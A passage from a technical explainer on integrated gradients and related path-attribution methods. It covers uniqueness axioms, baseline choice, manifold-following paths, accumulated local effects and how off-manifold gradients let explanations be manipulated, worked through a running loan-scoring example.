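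Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, found a deeper problem with the first step. Friedman's theorem does not carry over directly to machine learning because the setting is different. In the shop example, doubling the attribution from one order, (5000, 0), and subtracting the attribution from the other, (0, 5000), gives (10000, −5000). This combination still has all four properties, but it gives the price a negative share even though raising the price never lowers revenue. An additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity, rules this out. Under it, attributions cannot be negative if the output does not fall along any path from baseline to input that never turns back. With this axiom in place of implementation invariance, Lundstrom et al. proved that, for smooth models, the only remaining methods are weighted averages over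 paths that never turn back. They extended the result to ReLU networks under conditions on where the paths meet the corners.

The second step fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value. Lerma and Lucas refute the uniqueness claim by constructing paths that are straight in those cases and bend in others, though they call their example artificial and see no reason to stop using straight lines.

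A simpler bent path appears in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), for features between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

For x₁x₂ at (1, 0.5), with a baseline of (0, 0), this path gives 0.4 and 0.1, while the straight line gives 0.25 to each. Measuring x₂ in units half as large turns the same input into (1, 1). The path is then straight, and its attributions change to 0.25 each, even though only the units have changed.

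Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in the version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, use this defect to repair the claim. They add affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Any two inputs that differ from the baseline in every feature can then be rescaled into each other, so the method must use the same path for all of them, stretched to fit each input. Symmetry requires that path to be the diagonal, and stretching a diagonal always gives a straight line. Among methods that use a single path that never turns back, integrated gradients is therefore the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

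The restriction to a single path excludes Shapley–Shubik by assumption, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove results that do not need this restriction. In one, the deciding axiom is proportionality, which requires each feature's share to be proportional to its value if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. This makes sense when the features are dollars from different investors, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning. Another result starts from products of powers of the features. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x₁, which enters the product a hundred times, whereas the Shapley method gives each feature half.

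Other attribution methods have uniqueness results too. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, prove one for Baseline Shapley, a version of the Shapley method for machine learning models. They also warn that researchers have turned the Shapley value into many attribution methods that give very different results, so its uniqueness in game theory doesn't determine which one to use. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly doubt that any attribution method is best for every purpose, and suggest using the less common axioms to decide where integrated gradients is suitable.

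### Choosing a baseline

These theorems all hold for a given baseline. Changing the baseline can change the attributions, and each set is correct for its own comparison. When the baseline is the average applicant, at (0, 0), the lender's applicant gets 2 for income and −1 for debt. When the baseline is someone with the same income as the applicant and average debt, at (1, 0), income gets 0 and debt still gets −1. The total is now −1 because the new baseline has a score of 2.

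Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the baseline to represent the absence of a signal and to produce an output near zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole output. They used a black image for photographs and, for text, a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word.

A baseline of zero can be a poor way to represent a missing feature. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a medical model with blood sugar as one of its features. A reading of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it would get zero attribution, because it equals the baseline. For the same reason, black pixels get zero attribution with a black baseline, as they do with gradient times input.

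Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee examined several replacements for the black baseline. The image farthest from the original avoids the problem with black pixels, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent missing information. A blurred copy is closer to what people mean by missing information, but it gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise will match some of the pixels by chance, and these get almost no credit. Averaging over many random baselines reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose the distribution to draw them from.

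Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw the baselines from the training data. Their method, expected gradients, is the average of integrated gradients over those baselines:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′))]

Here x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Completeness still holds on average, so the attributions sum to the output at x minus the mean output over the training data. For the lender's applicant they are again 2 and −1, because the average baseline is (0, 0). A computer can estimate the attributions by drawing one x′ and one α at a time, without computing a full integral for every baseline. This made the method fast enough for Erion and colleagues to use during training, where they penalised a network for attributions that conflicted with prior knowledge,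 such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels.

They also compared expected gradients with other methods in 18 tests on artificial data with correlated features. Each test keeps or removes the features that a method ranks highly and measures the effect on the model. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients in 17 of the 18, mostly by a small margin. In a typical test, expected gradients scored 3.73 and integrated gradients 3.67, against 0.10 for plain gradients and 0.03 for random rankings. The gap between plain gradients and the two path methods is much more informative than the gap between expected and integrated gradients, although tests that remove features measure contribution, which plain gradients are not meant to measure. The reported significance level for the win over integrated gradients treats the tests as independent, but they are variations on the same procedure.

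### What one number per feature leaves out

Path attributions satisfy completeness but not local importance. Srinivas and Fleuret's *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that, for networks made of linear pieces, no attribution method can satisfy both in general. Local importance there means that the scores depend only on which piece contains the input, not on where in that piece the input lies. Completeness, in the paper's broad sense, means that one can calculate the output from the scores and the input, or the change in output if there is also a baseline with its own scores.

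The proof works by counting parameters. On one piece, a function of n features has n slopes and a constant, which are n + 1 numbers, so n scores cannot record them all. Two pieces with different functions must therefore sometimes share the same scores, and then nobody can recover the output from them. Exceptions include ReLU networks without constant terms and cases in which the input and the baseline lie on the same piece. The lender's model has only one piece, so 2 and −1 can serve as both sensitivities and contributions at (1, 1).

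An example from the same paper shows that integrated gradients can rank features differently from local sensitivity. The function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4), the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6), so the feature with the larger attribution changes from x₂ to x₁ as the input moves away from the baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. The attributions are correct as an account of contributions, because x₂ contributed more on the first part of the path, but they would mislead anyone who wanted to know how a small change to the input would affect the output.

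Their remedy is to score the network's constants as well as its features. For the levelled-off function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the first constant gets the full score of 1 and the input gets 0. This satisfies both conditions without needing a baseline. But it does not explain how the input raised the output from 0 to 1, which was the reason for using a path.

People on the online forum LessWrong have discussed whether completeness is worth having. In *Interpretability*, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defend integrated gradients for a somewhat different task, measuring how strongly the units in one layer of a network influence those in the next. They add an axiom that if the layer's activity lies entirely along one axis after the coordinates are rotated, that axis should get all the credit. They sketch a proof that this axiom excludes every path except the straight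 line, and every average over other paths. The axiom suits hidden layers, where the choice of axes is often arbitrary. It is less compelling for input features such as income and debt, because few people want to know the influence of a mixture of the two.

One commenter objected that nobody should care about derivatives at the baseline and that completeness isn't worth wanting. They thought no sensible method could provide completeness, or divide up credit in general. Someone replied, without much confidence, that scores hardly count as attributions without some constraint of this kind. Another commenter asked whether it would be faster to set a unit to its baseline and see what changes. That is faster for a single connection, but for all the connections between two layers of 1,000 units it takes about a million forward passes, while integrated gradients with 100 points takes about 100,000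 forward and backward passes. Apollo Research admits it has no principled way to choose the baseline.

The shop example helps to assess the objection to completeness. Setting either the number of machines or the price to zero reduces revenue by 5,000 dollars. These effects add up to 10,000 dollars, twice the revenue, but each accurately describes what would happen without that feature. Completeness matters when someone has to divide exactly 5,000 dollars between the two, for instance as bonuses for the sales team and the people who set the price. The path then determines how the model's total is divided.

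## Does path integration account for inputs that move together?

Path integration does not account for inputs that move together. Although the path from the baseline to the input changes many features at once, a path attribution adds up partial derivatives, and each of these holds the other features fixed, as in a saliency map. Choosing a different path changes the points at which the derivatives are evaluated, but it never transfers credit from one feature to another.

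### Features can move together without sharing credit

We can test this on a path that follows the lender's data. Applicants with one more unit of income have, on average, 0.8 more units of debt, so the path first goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0.8) in a straight line. Debt alone then rises by 0.2 to reach the applicant at (1, 1). On the first leg the score rises by 1.2, which is the total derivative for income. A path attribution splits this rise into 2 for the change in income and −0.8 for the change in debt, instead of crediting income with the full 1.2. The second leg adds −0.2 for debt, so the attributions are 2 and −1, the same as on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

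A linear model's attributions are the same on every path because its partial derivatives are constant. The path also makes no difference for any other additive model, meaning a sum of functions of one feature each, even if those functions are curved. Each feature's attribution is the change in its own function from the baseline to the input.

Suppose the lender also records each applicant's rent, which has a correlation of 0.95 with income, but the model ignores rent. Applicants with high rents get higher scores on average, but the partial derivative for rent is zero everywhere, so rent gets an attribution of zero. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the attribution is zero on any path, including paths that adapt to the model.

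### Where the path goes

Correlation can therefore affect a path attribution only through the points where the method evaluates the partial derivatives. These points matter when features interact. Suppose f = x₁x₂ and, in real data, x₂ is always the square of x₁. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature an attribution of 1/2. Its midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), but in real data x₂ is 0.25 when x₁ is 0.5. The path along the real curve gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

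The formula x₁x₂ is as reliable at (0.5, 0.5) as anywhere else, but a trained network may be less reliable on inputs unlike its training data. Real inputs often lie on or near a surface with fewer dimensions than the input has features, called the data manifold. An integration path can pass through points away from this surface, known as off-manifold points, and include their untested gradients in the attribution.

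How far a straight line strays from realistic inputs depends on the data and the baseline. The lender's features are jointly normal and the baseline is the average applicant, so every earlier point on the line is more common than the applicant at (1, 1). A photograph that brightens from black passes through dim photographs, which are not very unusual either. Expected gradients draws its baselines from the training data, so a line between two real photographs passes through blends of them that look like double exposures.

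Genetic data give a more extreme case. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) studies a classifier for Parkinson's disease that combines brain scans with genetic variants. A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each of these three values. A straight line from 0 to 1 passes through half a copy, which has no vector, so the network has no output or gradient there, and integration has to run between the vectors. A straight line between vectors is computable, but it can still cross combinations of variants that nobody in the data has. An older method for text moves each coordinate to its nearest valid value, which makes each variant valid on its own, but the combination may not be.

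### Paths that follow the data

Niwarthana and colleagues build their path from the genotypes of people in the training data. They link each genotype to its nearest neighbours, measuring distance by the number of variants at which two genotypes differ. They find the shortest route through these links from a healthy person's genotype to the patient's, integrate along each segment of the route, and average the results over several healthy starting points.

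A variant that is the same at both ends of the shortest route might change along the way and change back, so it could receive credit despite having no net change. Niwarthana and colleagues prevent this by allowing only intermediate people who match both ends wherever the ends agree. Their method keeps completeness and gives zero credit to any variant that the model ignores. It loses symmetry, because two variants with equal roles in the model may change on different segments of the route.

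Every path would give the same answer for an additive model, so the researchers first checked for signs that the variants interact. The full classifier had an area under the curve, a standard measure of how well it separates patients from healthy people, of 0.732, compared with 0.681 for an otherwise identical classifier with an additive genetic part. When they removed and restored the top-ranked variants, the new paths identified influential variants better than integrated gradients did. However, the points between neighbouring people are still unobserved, and if a patient's nearest neighbour is as far away as the baseline, the route is little better than a direct one.

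*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a variational autoencoder to learn the data manifold for photographs. One of the autoencoder's two networks compresses an image into a short code, and the other, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the code. The decoder's images form a surface that approximates the manifold. The integration path is the shortest route along that surface from a black image to the photograph, where distance means how much the decoded image changes. In one example, the pixels around a dog's nose appear first.

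The straight line moves all pixels in lockstep, so it is odd that they criticise it for implying "a complete independence amongst pixels". A better complaint is that the proportions in which the pixels move never depend on what the picture shows. On the curved path, pixels that belong together tend to change together, but each is still credited only with its own partial derivative times its own movement.

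Zaher and colleagues report lower infidelity for their method than for integrated gradients. Infidelity is the squared error in predicting from the attributions how the output responds to perturbations. On photographs of pets it was 1.86 for their method and 7.65 for integrated gradients, and on flowers it was 3.46 and 15.26. They also altered images so that integrated gradients would produce the map of a different picture while the classification stayed the same. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged map, their method scored between 0.71 and 0.91 across three networks and both datasets, and integrated gradients scored between 0.35 and 0.48.

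The setup favoured the new method in three ways. The researchers trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs, so the training images necessarily lay on the decoder's surface. The black baseline could lie near that surface because they had added black and white images to the autoencoder's training data. The attack targeted the straight line, though the researchers acknowledge that someone could design an attack on their own method.

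A later comparison by another group is much less favourable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, tested ten methods on three networks and three datasets, including the same pets and flowers. One of their measures, DiffID, is the confidence score when pixels are added to an image in order of attribution, minus the score when they are deleted in the same order. Manifold integrated gradients scored below ordinary integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset, but the two never differed by more than 0.025, so staying near the data made almost no difference on this measure.

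### Paths that follow the model or the picture

Guided integrated gradients uses the model's partial derivatives to choose its path. At each step, it moves only 10% of the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, choosing those with the smallest partial derivatives in absolute value. This is meant to avoid the noise that builds up where the model's output has levelled off. In one of Kapishnikov and colleagues' examples, the output was level over the last 70% of the straight-line path.

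Choosing a path from the model's derivatives can lead it through uncommon inputs. In the lender's model, debt has the smaller derivative, so it changes first and the path turns at (0, 1), an applicant with average income and high debt. Such an applicant is less than half as common as the one at (1, 1), while the straight line passes only through applicants more common than the one at (0, 1). The attributions are 2 for income and −1 for debt on either path. Kapishnikov and colleagues recognise this risk and offer a version that returns to the straight line at evenly spaced anchor points.

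Their results show that the anchors can greatly affect performance. They measured how well the attributions separated pixels that people had marked as the object from the other pixels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the free path scored 0.712 and integrated gradients 0.655. An edge detector that does not use the network scored 0.610, so the score depends on more than faithfulness to the model. On 165 retinal images from a test for diabetic eye disease, the free path scored only 0.619, integrated gradients 0.833, and the path with 20 anchors 0.863.

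To get a test with a known answer, Kapishnikov and colleagues also moved an image along a loop through two random points and back to itself. Every loop has a reverse that cancels it, so each pixel's average attribution over all loops is zero, and they treated zero as the correct answer. Guided integrated gradients had a mean squared error 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than integrated gradients did. But zero is correct only for the average, because interactions can leave some pixels with positive totals and others with negative ones on a single loop. The test seems to measure how little a method's attributions depend on the path it takes.

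Later studies disagree about whether the guided path is an improvement. Kim and colleagues found that the guided path had a higher DiffID than the straight line on all three of their ImageNet networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared the two paths on six networks in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They found the guided path worse on every network in two of three tests that add or remove pixels.

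Whether a "geodesic", or shortest path, keeps to realistic inputs depends on how the method measures distance. Manifold integrated gradients derives its measure of distance from the decoder, while *FRInGe* (2026) describes a method called Geodesic Integrated Gradients that derives it from the network's own derivatives.

Kim and colleagues propose spectral integrated gradients, which arranges the differences between baseline and photograph in a grid and uses singular value decomposition to break the grid into simple patterns ordered by size. The path adds the largest patterns first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. It follows neither the data distribution nor the model, and its intermediate pictures need not look like real photographs. For the lender's applicant, the grid is a single row of two numbers, which has only one pattern, so the path is the straight line.

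This method had the best DiffID in seven of the nine combinations. With the Inception network on ImageNet, it scored 0.378, against 0.192 for integrated gradients and 0.194 for manifold integrated gradients. In a timing test, it took only about 16% longer than integrated gradients. So the largest gains over the straight line came from a path that does not use information about which pixels usually occur together. Kim and colleagues caution that their path is optimal only in how well each partial picture approximates the whole, which does not guarantee faithful attributions. In a small trial on text, the method approached the performance of integrated gradients only with settings that brought its path close to the straight line.

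### Keeping the line and changing the weights

Two other methods from 2026 leave the path straight. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) draw baselines at random from the line itself and average the results. They prove that this is the same as giving each partial derivative a weight, which for evenly spread baselines is the distance already covered:

PSIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ t (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

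The lender's applicant now gets 1 for income and −0.5 for debt. These add up to 0.5, the applicant's score minus the average score along the line, so completeness in its original form no longer holds. The attributions are supposed to be more stable. If the gradients contain random noise that is independent from point to point, the variance of each attribution falls to a third.

This gain is smaller than it appears. Halving the attributions would by itself cut their variance to a quarter. In the lender's model, the attributions fall by 50% but the standard deviation of the noise falls by only 42%, so the noise grows relative to the signal. The weights also discount the early part of the path, where a function that later levels off increases. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the attribution drops from 1 to 0.25. Kamalov and colleagues tested their method only on three formulas with three variables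 each.

Entropy-regularized integrated gradients, Myana and colleagues' method, divides each small change in the output among the features according to the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the partial derivative for feature i and τ is a setting, usually 3, that controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. The weights add up to 1, so completeness holds. But exp(0) is 1, so a feature with a derivative of zero still gets a share. With rent included as an ignored third feature, the lender's applicant gets 0.61 for income, 0.23 for debt and 0.16 for rent. Debt gets positive credit although it lowers the score. Rent finally gets some credit too, but its correlation with income has nothing to do with it. Shoe size would get the same 0.16.

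In Myana and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the method did about as well as the best alternative at ranking pixels, and its attributions were about 55 times more stable under small changes to the input. Some of that stability probably comes from the scores being more even across pixels, since a map that always gave every pixel the same score would be perfectly stable. On the one measure that adjusts for the size of the attributions, the method beat the next-best one by a factor of 1.4 to 13. The researchers warn that low noise and stability do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

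The table compares the methods on the lender's applicant, with the average applicant as the baseline and rent as a feature that the model does not use.

| Method | What determines the path | Income, debt | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Baseline and input only | 2, −1 | 0 |
| Guided | The model's partial derivatives | 2, −1 | 0 |
| Manifold | A decoder trained on the data | 2, −1 | 0 |
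| Cohort paths | People in the training data | 2, −1 | 0 |
| Spectral | Patterns in the difference between baseline and input | 2, −1 | 0 |
| Path-sampled | Straight line, with later points counting more | 1, −0.5 | 0 |
| Entropy-regularized | Straight line, with shares based on squared derivatives | 0.61, 0.23 | 0.16 |

Sarpong and Commey treat the path as one of five choices that define an attribution, and they want studies to report it. The path doesn't affect the attributions for a linear model, but you need to know it to interpret the attributions for a network with interactions.

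### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects, Apley's alternative to the slope of the conditional expectation, also stays near real data. It replaces the single path with many short steps, each starting from a real case. The result is a curve showing how a model responds to one feature across a whole dataset, instead of an attribution for one prediction.

To compute the curve for income, we sort the applicants into narrow income bands. For each applicant in a band, we calculate the score with income at the band's lower edge and again at its upper edge, leaving that applicant's debt alone, and take the difference. We average these differences within each band and add up the averages from the lowest band to the highest. As the bands become narrower, this approaches

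ALE₁(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | X₁ = z] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the lowest income in the data up to x₁, and the constant makes the curve average zero.

Accumulated local effects compare each applicant with a copy who has a slightly different income and the same debt, so the debt cancels out. Apley likens this to the paired comparisons that statisticians use to remove nuisance factors. Across an income band 0.1 wide, every applicant's score rises by 0.2, whatever they owe, so the income curve has a slope of 2. The curve for debt has a slope of −1. The total derivative of 1.2 comes from comparing the average score in one income band with the average in the next, where people owe 0.08 more, so the difference is 0.12 instead of 0.2.

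Correlation still affects which partial derivatives enter the average. For f = x₁x₂ with two normal features and a correlation of 0.8, the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.8 among cases with x₁ = 1. The accumulated curve therefore has a slope of 0.8 at x₁ = 1, while the conditional expectation has a slope of 1.6. (Apley's printed formula for this example lacks a factor of 1/2.) Averaging over all cases regardless of x₁ would give a slope of 0. Apley doubts that either feature's separate effect means much when the interaction is this strong.

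Apley also repeated the simulation from the first section, whose points lie close to the line x₂ = x₁, but added noise to the responses and replaced the decision tree with neural networks. The accumulated curves were close to the true effects in all 50 runs. Partial dependence plots were often too inaccurate to be useful, because they combine each value of x₁ with every x₂ in the dataset, and most of those combinations lie far from the line. Networks of this kind predicted the data almost as well as the noise allowed, so a good fit did not ensure sensible predictions away from the data. This is also a reason to be wary of gradients from the parts of an integration path that lie off the data manifold.

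The method also takes little compute. For each feature, it needs two model evaluations per case, however many bands there are, whereas a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50.

Even a short step from a real case is realistic only if the features can vary somewhat separately. Apley made the correlation in these tests strong, but weak enough that the two effects could still be distinguished in the data. If every applicant's debt were exactly 0.8 times their income, moving applicants across even the narrowest band would take them off that line, and the slope of 2 would depend entirely on scores for applicants who do not exist.

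## If two models agree on the data, do their gradients agree?

Suppose that every applicant's debt x₂ equals their income x₁, both measured in standard deviations, so that all of the lender's data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The models 2x₁ − x₂, x₁ and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ then all give each applicant a score equal to their income, so no test on real applicants can distinguish them. But their gradients are (2, −1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). With income held fixed, more debt lowers the score in the first model, has no effect on it in the second and raises it in the third.

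The data determine only the sum of the two partial derivatives, which is the rate at which the score changes when income and debt rise together. The two partial derivatives can be any two numbers that add up to 1. Integrated gradients has the same problem. With the average applicant as the baseline, it gives the applicant at (1, 1) the same three pairs of numbers, and each pair satisfies completeness.

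At the original correlation of 0.8, the data can distinguish the models. The scores 2x₁ − x₂ and x₁ differ by x₁ − x₂, which has a variance of 0.4, compared with 1.8 for the lender's scores. At a correlation of 0.99, that variance is only 0.02, and a little noise in the scores could determine which model fits best.

### Changing the gradient but not the predictions

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that this freedom exists for any smooth classifier with D features whose data manifold has only d dimensions, where d is less than D. Near any point on the manifold, we can choose coordinates z₁, …, z_D such that the first d run along the manifold and the rest are zero on it. If f is the classifier's output on the manifold, define

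F(z) = f(z₁, …, z_d) + v_{d+1} z_{d+1} + … + v_D z_D.

The added terms are zero on the manifold, so F gives the same output as the original classifier for every real input. But the derivative of F in each direction that leaves the manifold is the corresponding v, which we can choose freely. In the lender's case, x₁ − x₂ is zero for every applicant. Adding 0.5(x₁ − x₂) to the average of the two features gives x₁, and adding 1.5(x₁ − x₂) gives 2x₁ − x₂. A curved manifold may need many overlapping patches of coordinates. Anders and colleagues blend the patches with smooth weights that sum to 1, which leaves the outputs on the manifold unchanged.

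So someone can choose almost any saliency map and find a classifier that produces it without changing a prediction on the data. The d derivatives along the manifold don't change, and the other D − d match the chosen map exactly. If we rescale the maps so that no two corresponding entries differ by more than 1, the mean squared error is at most d/D. For images of 784 pixels on a 30-dimensional manifold, that is less than 0.04. But this error is averaged over all directions, so a small value is less impressive when the original gradient is much larger along the manifold than away from it.

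Anders and colleagues also use a loan model as an example. A bank scores applicants on gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and on income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient consists of these weights, so it shows the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Gender's share of the total absolute weight falls from 90% to less than 0.1%.

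The partial derivative for gender is still 0.9, because gender isn't tied to the other features. An auditor who compared a man and a woman with the same income and tax would find the same difference in their scores as before. The manipulation misleads only someone who compares the sizes of the derivatives, which is how people usually read a saliency map.

For images, Anders and colleagues couldn't write down the altered model, so they trained it. They took a copy of an ordinary classifier and penalised it for outputs that differed from the original's and for explanations that differed from a picture of the number 42. They used the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). On test images, the structural similarity between the explanations and the 42 was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The method worked for plain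 gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

When the target was the plain gradient, accuracy fell from 98.97% to 98.84% on digits, from 94.72% to 94.58% on clothing and from 92.47% to 91.77% on photographs. The paper's text gives the change as about 0.2%, but it was 0.94 percentage points for gradient times input on photographs. So the original and altered networks agree closely on real images, but without the perfect agreement in the theorem.

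### Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that the data determine. The directions in which an input can move slightly while staying on the manifold make up its tangent space. Projecting the gradient onto this space removes the part at right angles to the manifold. On the line x₁ = x₂, the projection of a gradient (g₁, g₂) is

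((g₁ + g₂)/2, (g₁ + g₂)/2),

which is (0.5, 0.5) for all three of the lender's models. The total derivative on this line is 1 for each feature, because income and debt always rise together, and the projection divides that 1 between them. In the bank's example, the projected gradient is (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) both before and after the manipulation, and gender has 88% of the total.

With real data, the tangent space has to be estimated first. For digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed for the photographs, because a photograph's nearest neighbours are not slightly altered versions of it. For these, Anders and colleagues trained autoencoders and used the directions in which the decoder's output changed most, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expect the estimate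 to be difficult and require a lot of computation for larger photographs such as those in ImageNet.

The projected maps of the original and altered networks looked similar. Anders and colleagues then trained networks specifically to distort the projected maps and found this considerably harder than distorting plain gradients. They also applied the projection to integrated gradients. Points on the path that lie off the manifold have no tangent space, so the method uses the tangent space at the input for the whole path.

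Projection requires a sharp distinction between directions that belong to the data and directions that don't. The lender's data don't provide one at a correlation of 0.8, because the applicants spread over the whole plane. Every direction is therefore tangent, and the projected gradient of 2x₁ − x₂ is still (2, −1). However, the direction (1, 1) accounts for 90% of the variance. An analyst who treats the remaining 10% as noise and fits a line to the data will get (0.5, 0.5) instead. Debt's sign in the explanation then depends on how many dimensions the analyst keeps, a choice that has nothing to do with the model.

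The result also depends on units, because rescaling one feature changes which directions are at right angles. If the lender measures debt in units half as large, the line becomes x₂ = 2x₁ and the projected gradient is (0.2, 0.4) for all three models. Multiplying by the applicant's new feature values, 1 and 2, gives contributions of 0.2 for income and 0.8 for debt, compared with 0.5 each in the old units.

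The discarded part of the gradient sometimes matters. An applicant who pays off a loan while their salary stays the same leaves the line x₁ = x₂. For each unit of debt repaid, the score rises by 1 under the model 2x₁ − x₂, stays the same under x₁ and falls by 0.5 under (x₁ + x₂)/2. The plain gradients predict these changes correctly, but the projected gradient predicts a fall of 0.5 for every model.

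### What ordinary training does to the gradient

Most networks have not been altered to mislead anyone, so which of the agreeing models we get depends on ordinary training. In a linear model, gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights by multiples of the training inputs. If x₁ = x₂ in every input, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its initial value. Training that starts from weights of (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while starting from (0.5, −0.5) leads to (1, 0), and starting from (1.5, −1.5) leads to (2, −1). Networks usually start from random weights, so the explanation we get can depend on chance.

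Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer and data on a flat surface. They train only the weights between the input and the hidden layer. The part of those weights at right angles to the data never changes, so it remains random. If the data leave out ℓ of the d input dimensions, and k of the m hidden units are active for a given input, then the off-manifold part of the gradient very probably has a length of at least

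√(kℓ / 2md),

provided ℓ is large. With half the units active and half the dimensions missing, this is about 0.35. Under further conditions, a small step off the manifold is enough to change the predicted class. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large weights during training, makes the off-manifold gradient smaller.

Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in the CIFAR10 photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. The remaining directions contain the other 10%, so training does affect the weights there. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), which applies the theorem to text, warns that on a curved manifold a simple method can mistake off-manifold directions for directions along the manifold.

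Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of the gradient lies along the manifold in trained networks. To know the manifold exactly, they trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits and used its decoder to generate new ones. These images have 1,024 pixels but lie on a 10-dimensional surface. Bordt and colleagues then trained a classifier on them to more than 99% accuracy. On average, the part of its gradient along the manifold was 0.31 times as long as the full gradient. For a random vector, the ratio would be about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

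Ordinary training therefore produced gradients that were far from random, but most of each gradient still lay off the manifold. The parts along and off the manifold are at right angles, so we compare their shares by squaring their lengths. A ratio of 0.31 means that about 10% of the squared length was along the manifold and 90% off it. A network that Bordt and colleagues trained to resist adversarial changes had a ratio of 0.68, or about 46% along the manifold.

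During training, the ratio began at the level of a random vector, rose quickly and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the fall. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high ratio. Bordt and colleagues constructed a classification problem on which a very wide network makes no errors, yet its gradient is tangent to the manifold for nearly half the inputs and perpendicular to it for nearly half. This network's off-manifold gradients came from training on the task alone, unlike those of the networks in Anders and colleagues' experiments.

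Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input all had higher ratios than the plain gradient on each of six datasets. In a user study with photographs, participants thought gradient times input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient did, by 217 choices to 36. This is evidence about how the maps look, but as Bordt and colleagues point out, a map can look good without describing the model. A random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, although it has no connection to the network. They therefore propose that alignment with the manifold is necessary for a good explanation, but not sufficient.

 

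Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why robust training brings the gradient closer to the manifold. They call a model off-manifold robust if its output changes less in response to noise that leaves the manifold than to noise along it. For small random noise of variance σ², the mean squared change in output is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. For the off-manifold part of the noise alone, the mean squared change is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. A model is therefore off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

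The table applies this to the lender's models on the line x₁ = x₂.

| Model | Gradient | Share of squared length off the line | Projected gradient | Starting weights that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ | (2, −1) | 90% | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0% | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

Robust training often adds a penalty for large gradients. The penalty applies equally in all directions, but reducing the gradient along the manifold makes predictions on real data worse, while reducing it off the manifold does not change them. In a linear model, a penalty on large weights removes the off-manifold part of the gradient completely. In the lender's model, this leaves equal weights slightly below 0.5.

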